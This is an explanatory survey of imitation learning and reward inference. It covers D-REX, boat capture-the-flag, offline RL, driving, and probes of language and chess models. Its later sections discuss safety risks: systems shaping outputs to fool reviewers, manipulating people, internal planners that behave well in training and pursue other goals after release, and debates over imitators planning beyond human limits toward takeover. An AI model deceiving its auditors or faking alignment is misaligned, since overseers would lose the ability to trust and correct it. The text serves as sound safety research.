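In the walker's case, the clone takes the muddy path 10% of the time without noise, 30% with half its choices random, and 50% with all of them random. The best-ranked walks contain the least mud, so the learned reward penalizes mud. A system that maximizes this reward always takes the dry path. A feature that is equally common at every noise level, such as the weather, gets no weight in the reward.

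The tempted viewer's clone watches another episode on 80% of nights. That falls to 65% when half its choices are random and 50% when all of them are. D-REX ranks the 80% policy highest and learns that watching is good. But if sleep is better, the random policy is the best of the three, because it sleeps most often. The ranking adds no evidence about what the person wants beyond the original demonstrations. It adds a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, that the person does better than chance and that randomness makes things worse.

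Brown and colleagues checked this assumption in two simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and found that scores fell almost steadily as they added noise. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a later paper that proposes a rival method, questions whether this holds in more complex tasks. It also objects that D-REX treats all the demonstrations as equally skilled.

The demonstrators for D-REX were again partly trained programs. They supplied one demonstration for each robot task and ten for each game.

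| Task | Demonstrator's average | Best demonstration | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | 188 | −116 | 85 | 973 |
| Breakout | 35 | 59 | 30 | 0.3 | 95 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 554 | 801 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 |

Here cloning had the recorded actions, and it scored close to the demonstrator's average on most tasks. D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. On Q\*bert, which the table leaves out, D-REX scored 22,544 against a best demonstration of 850. It did this by exploiting a known loophole in the game, which a demonstrator may not want.

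Many games reward a player simply for staying alive, so a learned reward could succeed just by encouraging survival. Brown and colleagues tested this by training a program that got one point for every step it survived, and D-REX beat it in every game except Pong. They also trained each policy three times and reported the run with the best true score, which a designer who didn't know the true score couldn't have done.

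They also give a condition that guarantees an improvement over the demonstrator:

best possible total − demonstrator's total > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and d measures the gap between the trained policy's feature totals and the best policy's. With γ = 0.99, d = 0 and e = 0.01, the right side is 2. If the best possible total is 100, the guarantee covers a demonstrator who scores 90 but not one who scores 99. A poor demonstrator leaves more room for improvement, provided that the reward can still be learned accurately from the recordings.

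### Capture the flag

D-REX ranked play by how noisy it was, but a noisy player sometimes wins a competitive game. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, adapted the method to a capture-the-flag game between two teams of two boats. A person played 50 games in a simulator, controlling both boats on one team against a program, and won 47.

Like D-REX, SPLASH clones the person's behavior, adds noise to the clone and learns a reward from games ranked by how much noise was added. It discards any pair of games in which the noisier one had the better score or result. It also trains the reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at the start, and lower at the end of a lost one. Both changes require someone to define the score and what counts as winning, which is easy in capture the flag but hard for a task like giving advice.

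The learned reward tracked the score of unseen games more closely than D-REX's reward did, but Crowley and colleagues did not report training a policy on the learned reward. The boats they then raced on the Charles River in Boston ran the cloned policy, which lost one game, won one and tied one. Those three games are evidence about cloning, although Crowley and colleagues present them as support for the reward-learning method.

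Two policies cloned from the same 50 games performed very differently. One learned which of seven maneuvers the person had chosen, such as "guard" or "retreat", while ready-made programs did the steering. It won 99 of 100 simulated games against the opposing program. The other learned the low-level steering and speed commands and won only two of its 100 games.

### Recordings with rewards attached

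Some logs record a reward for each step, so a system does not have to infer the rewards. Learning from a fixed log of this kind is called offline reinforcement learning. Suppose the commuter's log contains two trips. On one she took 10 minutes to reach the roundabout and 20 minutes from there, and on the other she took 20 and then 10. A policy cloned from both trips picks each half at random from the two and averages 30 minutes. A method that uses the recorded times can combine the two fast halves into a 20-minute trip that she never made.

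*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares offline reinforcement learning with behavioral cloning in theory and in simulated robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games. Offline reinforcement learning can do significantly better than cloning when rewards are rare or the data is noisy. In some environments it can outperform cloning even when all the data comes from an expert. On long tasks, a policy trained with offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy recordings with rewards can beat one cloned from expert recordings.

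This supports recording outcomes, and only indirectly supports IRL. If a navigation app stores how long each trip took, it can improve on the commuter's routes without inferring what she wants, as long as she wants only speed. If she also wants a view of the river, the app would still choose a faster route without one.

### Programs and people as demonstrators

Most of these comparisons used programs as demonstrators because programs can easily produce demonstrations and their true reward is known. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested whether such demonstrations can replace human ones. They varied more than 50 design choices in adversarial imitation and trained over 500,000 agents, using both kinds of demonstrations. They concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that algorithms developed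 using only artificial demonstrations may perform poorly when learning from people.

Their study covers only adversarial imitation, but the same problem may well arise with other methods. A partly trained game program chooses its actions from the last few frames, so its behavior fits the usual decision model well, while a person also acts on memory, habit and boredom. D-REX assumes that adding randomness makes performance worse, which is a safer assumption for a program already improving at the true reward than for a person with a settled bad habit. In the chess studies described earlier, weakened engines also made different mistakes from weak human players.

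The evidence that reward learning beats a flawed demonstrator is therefore strongest for simulated demonstrators. T-REX beat novices in three of five games, which is encouraging, but its ranking of the demonstrations came from the game's score, and a household task has no such score.

### Taking a reward to a new environment

A system with the walker's reward could plan again after the fence went up, which the cloned policy couldn't do. But that works only if the recordings reveal the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment.

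The walker's choice depended on m − 2c before the fence and on m − 5c after it, where m is the mud penalty and c is the step cost. If a system overestimates m by 2 and c by 1, the errors cancel before the fence, but after it they change m − 5c by 2 − 5 = −3, which can reverse the route.

Skalse and Abate's theorem about changed dynamics, discussed earlier, is a worst-case version of this problem. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how to reduce it by choosing where to collect demonstrations. They measure how much an environment reveals about each possible error in the reward. For an error of Δm in the mud penalty and Δc in the step cost, with β = 1, the amount before the fence is

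p(1 − p) × (Δm − 2Δc)²

where p is the probability of the dry path. This is zero for the cancelling errors above. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 when the walker splits 90/10. After the fence, the split is 31/69 and the factor is 0.21, so each walk reveals more than twice as much about the combination of m and c that it tests.

Their method first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests one from the environment that would add the most to what the earlier demonstrations revealed. For a new environment, the resulting guarantee has two parts:

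shortfall ≤ a term that shrinks with more demonstrations + a term for what none of the recorded environments reveals

The first term shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second does not depend on that number, and only a more varied set of environments can reduce it. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result because that result allows rewards of any form. Villin and colleagues assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features with bounded weights, which limits the damage the hidden part of the reward can do.

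They also assume that the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy planner with a known α. If the demonstrator deviates from it, for example because the designer has the wrong α, the guarantees still hold, but with an extra error proportional to how much worse than optimal the demonstrator is. This error may be tolerable for a walker who slips now and then. The tempted viewer gets only 0.2 of an available 1 per night, so the guarantee would probably be too weak to be useful.

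The experiments used simulated demonstrators in small random environments with 20 situations and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, and Villin and colleagues measured its worst shortfall over 1,000 new environments. The table shows these shortfalls multiplied by 100, and lower is better. In the "even" column, the ten training environments differ from one another by about the same amount. In the "uneven" column, some are alike and others are unusual.

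| Method | Training environments | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, most informative environment each time | Ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | Ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioral cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Adversarial imitation | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With demonstrations from one environment, cloning transferred better than IRL in both columns, contrary to the usual argument for learning a reward. One likely reason is that the reward's features only marked which situation and action occurred. None of them acted like the penalty per step that connected the walker's old route to the new one. IRL therefore optimized a partly arbitrary reward, while the cloned policy repeated sensible actions. RIME, which imitates demonstrations from several environments, did far better in the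 even case than IRL with demonstrations from one, so the variety of demonstrations mattered there at least as much as learning a reward.

Choosing environments well can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In a set of 100 random mazes, active selection did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were unreachable. The simulated demonstrator wanders evenly through such a maze, which shows that all the ordinary squares are equally good.

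### Predicting another driver

A robot car that has to merge in front of another driver needs to predict what that driver will do. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of making this prediction. A goal-based model assumes that the driver plans actions to earn a reward, so the robot has to learn only the reward. A black-box model learns the driver's behavior directly, as behavioral cloning does.

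The goal-based model needed much less data than the black-box model. It also coped better when the car met situations unlike its training data, which matters because the car's own maneuvers create new situations for the other driver. When Choudhury and colleagues made the goal-based model's assumptions about the driver wrong in various ways, the black-box model did better once it had enough interaction data.

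A rough calculation shows why the order can reverse. Suppose the goal-based model has two weights to learn and the black-box model has 40 probabilities. As in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results, let the error from limited data be the number of unknowns divided by the number of trips, n. Suppose also that the goal-based model's wrong assumptions add a permanent error of 0.05:

goal-based error = 0.05 + 2/n

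black-box error = 40/n

At 100 trips, the goal-based error is 0.07 and the black-box error is 0.40, so the goal-based method's wrong assumptions hardly matter. The errors are equal at 760 trips. At 4,000 trips, the goal-based error is still about 0.05, while the black-box error is 0.01. A designer can get past 760 trips faster by pooling data from more drivers, but this only works if those drivers behave alike.

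This comparison covers only prediction. The black-box model was more accurate, but the car couldn't use it to work out what the other driver wanted, and it would need this information to do the driver a favor.

### Maps, cars and robot arms

Inferring a reward requires both demonstrations and a way to find out what other actions would lead to. For route planning, a map supplies most of this information. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for road segments from the routes people had taken, using hundreds of millions of situations and recorded trips. They report a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide.

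Routes also suit IRL because people ask for directions between places that no recorded trip connects, and a reward attached to each road can be used to plan any of these routes. The main difficulty was the amount of computation that IRL's repeated planning takes. Near the start of a route, the method uses a computationally demanding planner that allows for human variability. For the rest, it uses a shortest-path planner that takes less computation.

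T-REX trained its Atari policies for 50 million frames, almost ten days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. That much practice is easier to get in a video game than in a real car, because an emulator can run much faster than real time and restart after every crash.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. Imitation alone worked well in ordinary traffic, which the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding reinforcement learning in a simulator, with simple rewards, cut failures in the most difficult scenarios by more than 38%. The researchers wrote the rewards by hand instead of inferring them from how people drive. The recordings supplied the human style of driving, which is hard to write down as a reward, and the rewards covered safety, which is easier.

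Robots that handle objects often have neither a good map nor a reliable simulator. Gao and colleagues point out that a camera image can show a cup's shape but leave its weight, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain. A reward for "hold the cup firmly" is of little use to a planner that can't predict whether the cup will slip. Cloning doesn't require that prediction, which helps explain why it remains the usual starting point for general robot policies in 2025 and 2026. Many of these policies are vision–language–action models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements.

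Cloning has its own data problem, because the policy needs recorded actions that its robot can perform. Gao and colleagues call the link between the recorded actions and the robot's own "action correspondence". A video of a person washing a cup doesn't record any motor commands, and one robot arm may be unable to make a movement that suits another. T-REX avoids this problem by learning a reward from situations alone. The same approach could in principle work with such videos, but the robot would then need a lot of practice to work out the actions.

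### Language models

A language model's environment dynamics are trivial, so a developer can generate as many practice answers as the computing budget allows and lacks only the reward.

*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) compared cloning with a reward learned from the same demonstrations. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, so no human mistakes were involved. The study trained GPT-2 on 25,600 answers for a task about harmless replies, and a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma on 42,700 answers for a task about helpful ones. Both models are much smaller than GPT-4.

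Supervised fine-tuning, which is cloning, slightly outscored GPT-4 on the harmless task, partly because GPT-4 refused some of the test questions. The clone fell short of GPT-4 on the helpful task, where good answers vary more. Sun and van der Schaar attribute this gap to cloning's log loss, which makes a small model spread its probability over all the demonstrator's answers, including the regions between good ones. Adversarial imitation tends instead to concentrate on a few kinds of answers that the demonstrator would plausibly give. In the pothole example, where cloning centered a single bell curve on the middle, a policy trained with the adversarial loss would steer to one side.

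Adversarial training of language models is unstable and takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a classifier once and used its score as the reward. A classifier trained to tell GPT-4's answers from the small model's can rely on differences in vocabulary and formatting without learning anything about quality. So they first fine-tuned the small model on the demonstrations, then trained the classifier to tell its answers after fine-tuning from its answers before. Both sets come from nearly the same model, so they differ mostly in what the demonstrations taught.

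The system uses the reward by generating many answers and returning the one with the highest score. GPT-4 then compared these answers with the plain fine-tuned model's. On the harmless task, it preferred the selected answers 68% of the time and the plain ones 18%, and on the helpful task, 93% and 3%. The reward did about as well as one learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, winning more often on the harmless task and less often on the helpful one.

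GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so these figures partly measure how closely the answers resemble GPT-4's. The selected answers also took much more computation, since the system generated many and kept one. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a developer with good demonstrations and no budget for human comparisons. The reward also depended on cloning, because the classifier learned what counts as better from the difference that cloning had made.

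## Whether imitation avoids the risks of modeling humans

Kumar and Garrabrant, who would like more safety research that avoids human models, count imitation as a human model too. They worry about how much a system knows about people, whether or not a designer put that knowledge there. Cloning still appears to have one safety advantage. A developer who fine-tunes a language model on people's answers never writes down a planner, meaning a model of how people choose their actions, so the design has no formula that could misclassify a temptation as a preference.

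### Five dangers, and what each one needs

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that audits of an AI system are less independent if the system models human judgment. They imagine a powerful AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its developers aren't sure that it is safe, so they first run it on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data, and inspect the results. The designs look sensible and come with arguments and metrics, but this is less reassuring if the system contains a model of human judgment.

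Suppose half of the possible designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A design that passes review then has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose the system has learned what reviewers look for and shapes its designs to match, so that reviewers approve 80% of the bad ones. A design that passes review then has only a 53% chance of being good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, which makes the exam score a worse measure of what the student knows.

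A system with no human model can still be selected to some extent for misleading its developers, because they scrap or debug versions whose designs look bad, and the surviving versions may be the ones that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker because it acts only when developers reject a version, while a system that models people can constantly optimize its designs to fool reviewers.

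A predictor of whether reviewers will say yes is enough for all of this, without an assumed planner. A cloned policy can acquire such a predictor from human planners, who write proposals partly to get them approved. But a pure clone produces proposals about as persuasive as the human ones rather than searching for the most persuasive design, so reviewers are in roughly the same position as with a human consultant.

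If a bug causes a system to pursue the wrong objective without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the objective be something abstract, such as solving puzzles. In their toy example, a system that maximizes an inferred human reward with the sign reversed seeks out what people most want to avoid, while a puzzle solver with the same bug avoids solving puzzles. Someone could also try to control a system that has accurate human values by threatening to harm what people care about.

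This danger applies most directly to IRL, which produces an explicit reward for a planner to maximize. A cloned policy has no such reward to reverse, but it may still contain internal quantities that describe people. Changing one of these can greatly alter its behavior, as a chess model described below illustrates.

**Manipulation.** A good psychological model of people makes it easier to predict their mistakes, the loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to a lie. Kumar and Garrabrant say that, among possible designs, a system with accurate models of people is close to one that uses those models to manipulate people. A system doesn't need a planner to do this either. A clone of human writers has learned from con artists as well as honest people, though without further training it should deceive only about as often as the writers would have in the same situation.

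**Simulated minds.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for mistreating a computation that matters morally, for example because it can suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant think a detailed model of a person is more likely than other computations to share whatever makes people matter. An IRL model with two feature weights and a value of β is very unlikely to share it. A cloned policy that reproduced everything a person would do and say would be more likely to, so imitation could be the riskier method in this respect.

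**Unexpected agents.** People pursue goals, so the best way to predict them may be to run something that also pursues goals. A system trained only to predict people might therefore develop a planner that nobody designed and that has the wrong goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling raises this risk, but only slightly. Inverse reinforcement learning also contains a planner, but the designer chose it and can inspect it.

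| Danger | What it needs | What pure cloning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Less independent audits | Knowledge of what reviewers approve, and pressure to get approval | Removes most of the pressure, keeps the knowledge |
| Errors that exploit knowledge | Information about what people want | Removes the explicit reward, may keep the information |
| Manipulation | Accurate psychology | Keeps the psychology, limits its use to roughly what people do |
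| Simulated minds | A detailed simulation | May make it more detailed |
| Unexpected agents | Prediction of people who plan | Replaces a visible planner with a possible hidden one |

Cloning removes the assumed planner, but that alone does not eliminate any of the five dangers, since all of them can arise from accurate knowledge of people. Cloning also leaves out the step in which a system optimizes hard against what it knows, and audits and manipulation are much less worrying without that step.

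Human models are hard to avoid entirely. The transit problem is about people, and even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever set them. Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that it is unclear how to make good use of a system without human models, because people's preferences are the most direct source of information about what is useful. They suggest that training in virtual worlds is much less likely to produce human models than training on human text and video. By this reasoning, language models are among the systems most likely to have human models, because they are first trained on human text.

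### What a chess model learned about its players

Researchers can check whether imitators learn about the people they copy. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained models with 25 and 50 million parameters on 16 million Lichess games. The models received each game as a string of characters and learned to predict the next character. Karvonen did not give them the rules, the board or the players' ratings.

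Training a model to predict human chess moves still rewards it for estimating the players' skill. Suppose weak players take a pawn offered as a trap 60% of the time and strong players 10%, and half the games come from each group. A model that can't tell the groups apart does best by predicting 35%, which gives an average log loss of 0.65 on that move. A model that has inferred the group from earlier moves has an average loss of 0.50. Behavioral cloning minimizes this loss, so it favors a policy that infers the demonstrator's skill.

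To test whether the models did this, Karvonen used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a network's internal numbers, called activations. The probe classified the player with the white pieces as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time with the larger trained model and 69.3% with a copy whose weights were random. Similar probes identified the contents of the board's squares with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the random copy.

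Karvonen then tested whether the model uses its estimate of skill. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, then added the difference between the two averages to its activations while it played against the weakest setting of Stockfish. Its win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. When he subtracted the difference instead, the win rate fell to 11.9%, which shows that a sign error can severely harm a system's play even when the system has no explicit reward.

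Adding skill had a larger effect when each game started with 20 random moves, raising the model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. This is probably because random moves look like beginners' play, so the model continued the games as beginners would. The probe classified 99.4% of these games as low skill. The model could play better than it did, but training had not rewarded better play.

This is evidence of narrow knowledge about demonstrators. A skill estimate contains no information about what players want, which in chess is nearly always to win. Karvonen notes that chess, with its fixed rules, lacks the ambiguity of ordinary language.

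### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe may score well because the input gives the answer away, whatever the network has learned. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two others. The floor is the score that simple features of the input achieve without the network. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful number is then

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

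Garg applied this to earlier claims about language models. One study had trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and economic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. A classifier that only counted short sequences of text in the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The data were role-played conversations written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' results don't show whether the model represents its user.

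Another claim held up better. Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation. A classifier that used only the wording scored 49% on the same statements, about the same as guessing. The probes closed 94% of the gap between that score and 100%.

Karvonen's skill probe recovered about 69% of the range between the random network's 69.3% and a perfect 100%, calculated as (90.5 − 69.3)/(100 − 69.3). This figure is rough because both ends of the range could be set differently. A classifier that counted common sequences of moves might do better than the random network, and using it as the floor would lower the share. No method could identify a player's rating perfectly from part of a game, so a realistic ceiling would be below 100%, which would raise the share.

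Even a probe that beats its baseline shows only that information is present. Garg notes that a network may not use the information a probe can decode. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations and watching the behavior, as Karvonen did. These changes are imprecise. When Karvonen erased a pawn from the model's internal board, 92% of the model's next moves were legal on the altered board, but its representation of the other pawns became less distinct.

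Information can also be present in a model without showing up in its answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes for information about who wrote a text and compared them with four baselines, including word counts and surface statistics such as sentence length. According to the paper, post-training, which comes after a model is first trained to predict text, changes how models read out what they represent. An auditor who only asks a model questions could therefore underestimate the information it contains about people.

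### Authors and characters

Many researchers think that language models infer things about writers, as the chess model did about players. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarizes this view, including a 2022 argument by Jacob Andreas that models can infer the intentions, beliefs and goals of a text's likely author. Someone who believes a medical myth would continue a text differently from a doctor, so inferring the belief helps the model predict what comes next.

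Models can sometimes go further and identify the individual. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to rate their familiarity with a name or username from 0 to 3, and found that they were more likely to name the authors they rated as familiar. They could also imitate writers they recognized, closely enough that a model attributed the imitation to the real person. Neither ability required assumptions about how the writers plan. No one has tested whether the imitations would fool people, but the result is close to the connection between modeling and manipulation that Kumar and Garrabrant feared.

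A model that learns from many authors also learns to play many characters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the helpful character that chatbots present by default to a single direction in their activations, which seems to reflect the character types the Assistant draws on. Deliberate prompts and some ordinary conversations can move a model away from the Assistant end of this direction.

This makes it harder to say what "the model's view of what people want" refers to. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks a model prefers while playing a given character, then applied each probe to other characters. The predictions leaned toward the preferences of the character the probe was trained on. They might have leaned especially toward the Assistant's preferences if those lay underneath every role, but they didn't. So an auditor who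 checks one character's preferences learns less about the others than the probe's score suggests.

### A hidden planner that expects too much of people

These models may also represent people incorrectly. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with a large set of human decisions. Whether they were simulating people's choices or predicting them, the models came closer to expected value theory, under which a person always picks the option with the highest average payoff, than to what people did.

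For example, under expected value theory, everyone should prefer a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $45, but many people take the $45. A model that assumes they will gamble may mistakenly infer from that choice that they have some special reason to dislike the gamble.

People also reason this way about each other. Liu and colleagues found that the inferences models drew from others' decisions were highly correlated with the inferences people drew. The models seem to have learned the theory that people apply to one another, which makes people look better than they are. They could easily have learned it from text, because writers often supply good reasons for what their characters did, though the models in the study had also gone through further training that may have contributed.

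A system can have something like a planner that no designer wrote. With IRL, a designer can at least read the planner and object to it, but researchers have to run experiments to find one in a language model, and the results conflict.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes the tested models as consistent and rational agents that don't replicate human thinking, across different prompts and temperatures. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, maximize expected gains unless instructed otherwise. In contrast, *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) had models and people choose repeatedly between options and learn from the results. Both chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight, and the models usually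 did so more strongly.

Results from Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. In a large set of experiments on economic and financial decisions, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often rational answers to questions about beliefs. This study and the other three mostly concern the choices that models make themselves, which may differ from what the same models predict people will do. Together with Liu and colleagues' results, the four studies give a designer little reason to assume that imitation has produced an accurate model of human error.

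### Would a good imitator plan too well?

If an imitator learns a planner, the planner might have the wrong limits. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues as follows:

1. A flexible model that favors simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, and that process includes planning.
2. It probably won't learn exactly the right process.
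3. It might therefore learn a planning process with aims that differ from the person's, which could be dangerous.

In his example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or has a reward that can't grow beyond some limit, and an imitator learns the planning without the limit. Suppose a shopkeeper plans a month ahead. Every order in the recordings pays off within a month, so a planner with no time limit would have made the same choices. But that planner might also start buying up competitors and then suppliers, because that brings in more over fifty years. "Plan for the best result" is also a shorter rule than "plan for the best result within a month, and don't bother with anything too elaborate."

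Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He noted that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless, and that developers could restrict the model to forms that can't plan in this way.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system that took control of humanity and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from a person, and so away from this behavior.

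Against Krueger, they argue that a predictor has to account for all of its data, and people clearly don't act like perfect planners with unlimited ambition. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper doesn't first take over the world to make sure it gets written. A model could treat people as ordinary in most situations and as perfect planners in a few, but this is more complicated than always treating them as ordinary. A developer also couldn't accidentally train only on perfectly planned actions, because people can't tell which actions those are.

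Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner weighs explanations by probability and starts out thinking an unlimited planner is 1,000 times as likely as a limited one, because the rule is simpler. It then sees the shopkeeper pass up a chance to gain power that an unlimited planner would take 99% of the time and a limited one would never take. This moves the odds by a factor of 100 toward the limited planner. After two such days the limited planner is ahead by 10 to 1, and after three by 1,000 to 1. The reply is therefore strong if recordings contain many chances like these, but if they contain none, the learner still favors the unlimited planner because its rule is simpler.

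In a discussion with Cohen, Krueger replied that neural networks don't learn this way. He described training as a mix of sudden insights, in which a network finds a very general explanation, and something closer to memorizing whatever that explanation doesn't fit. A network might learn to plan through one of these insights, then learn the exceptions, such as how far ahead people look and which shortcuts they take. In between, there would be a dangerous period when it plans but has not yet learned to plan like a person.

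Developers could avoid that period by using only the finished model, provided that training reliably gets past it. Cohen and Hutter expect it to, because an advanced algorithm should make a small change that leads to a better explanation. But training can only correct differences that show up in the recordings.

A planner that appeared early might also resist correction. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that, in trained systems generally, an internal planner could realize that it is in training, behave as its developers want so that training leaves its goals alone, and pursue those goals after release. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that this would happen in an imitator. First, a planner inside a network has only ever affected one calculation at a time, so it has no evidence that its choices matter beyond the current one. Second, its only useful contribution during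 training is to approve the output of whatever part of the network predicts the human. A component that always approved would do the same job, so training should gradually convert the planner's parameters to better uses. They acknowledge that the second reason depends on the network's design, such as whether different parts share weights.

Their main argument seems convincing for situations like the recorded ones. It is weaker elsewhere, for the same reasons that cloned driving policies drifted off the road. A policy can be called indistinguishable from a person only in the situations where someone has checked. An assistant that works alone for weeks, or learns that it is a program with thousands of copies, is in a situation that no demonstrator has been in, and where a real person might also behave oddly.

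### How much of a person to model

Even if a perfect imitator is safe, it may take a lot of resources to build. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, raised this objection with Cohen. An agent with a goal needs to model people only in as much detail as the goal requires. An imitator has to reproduce everything that affects people's behavior, including their tendencies to make errors and old memories triggered by an image, because training doesn't distinguish these from values and strategy. Dai worried that a careless team could therefore build a dangerous agent before a careful team could build a safe imitator.

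Cohen answered that an imitator only has to model people in the situations they will actually face, whereas an agent trying to take over the world has to predict how people would respond to every plan it considers, including those it rejects. For example, a clone of the commuter only needs to predict what she does at the roundabout, but an agent that wants her car has to predict how she would respond to an offer, a threat and a fake letter from the city. Cohen also expected an imperfect imitator to get the quirks wrong before it got the important things wrong, and thought that errors in the quirks would usually be harmless.

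Dai pointed out that in multiplayer video games, goal-seeking agents tend to reach human level before imitators do. Cohen replied that game-playing agents can usually model the other players with almost no extra work, by assuming that the others play as they do, and that this wouldn't work for modeling the population of a planet. Neither had measurements of how much data the two approaches need, so both were relying on intuition.

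Dai's point was about efficiency, but it also matters for the dangers Kumar and Garrabrant describe. If an imitator has to learn which images upset someone and which errors they make when tired, it learns things that a task such as scheduling deliveries doesn't need and that would help a manipulator.

Cohen's design for an imitator also included a way of handling unfamiliar situations. The system keeps a probability for each candidate model of the person. Before each action, it estimates how much it would learn from seeing what the person does, and if the estimate is above a threshold ε, it asks the person to act. Otherwise it acts on its combined prediction. When it acts alone,

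KL divergence between the person's true policy and the prediction < ε / (probability given to the true model)

The expected learning is the average divergence of the candidate models from the combined prediction, weighted by each model's probability. None of the terms is negative, so if the average is at most ε, the true model's term is too. With ε = 0.001 and a probability of 10% for the true model, its divergence is at most 0.01. Like the guarantees for ordinary cloning, this one requires the true model to be among the candidates. Cohen also acknowledged that there is no obvious way to get this kind of uncertainty from a normal neural network.

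### Going beyond the demonstrators

The argument that imitation is safe depends on the imitator being like a person, which also limits how useful it can be. The log loss is lowest when the policy matches the demonstrators. A clone can do somewhat better than they do by removing scattered errors, as the chess models trained on weak players did, but it has no obvious way to discover a proof or a medicine that none of them could.

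A recording captures what a person can do at the time, and a clone trained on it might not improve over months of work as the person would. Optimists about imitation reply that a good enough copy of someone who learns would also learn. Skeptics find this implausible in practice. They compare it to showing a network how a chess program improved from weak to grandmaster level through self-play, and expecting the network to continue improving to superhuman play without playing any games itself.

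Developers who want a system to exceed human ability have two main options. One is reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. For open-ended tasks, the reward usually comes from people's judgments of the results, so training optimizes the system against a model of what people approve of. This brings back the audit problem and adds pressure to win approval, which plain cloning lacked.

Even a little optimization for reviewers' scores can make bad proposals much more likely to be chosen. Suppose 5% of a clone's proposals are bad but so persuasive that reviewers score them above everything else. Someone who takes a single proposal gets a bad one 5% of the time, but someone who generates 50 and keeps the highest-scoring one gets a bad one about 92% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 50 is bad. Each proposal is as human as before, so the increase comes entirely from the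 selection. When proposals can be checked automatically, as when a program has to pass tests, the reward depends much less on a model of people, though someone still has to decide what to test for.

The other option is amplification, in which the system learns to imitate a person who has copies of the system as assistants. The person and the assistants can do more together than the person alone, so the new imitator is more capable, and the developer repeats the process with it. Each round is still imitation, but the person has to decide how to divide up the problem, which answers to trust and what counts as finished. A mistaken view of what people want can enter through those decisions and pass to the next round. Kumar and Garrabrant list amplification, debate and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning among the safety proposals with human modeling built into the basic setup.

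Today's leading language models combine imitation with reinforcement learning on rewards, some from human preferences and some from tasks with checkable answers. The models learn about people largely through imitation, and the rewards push them to use that knowledge. The argument that imitation is safe because no human has ever taken over the world therefore applies much better to the imitation than to the reinforcement learning.

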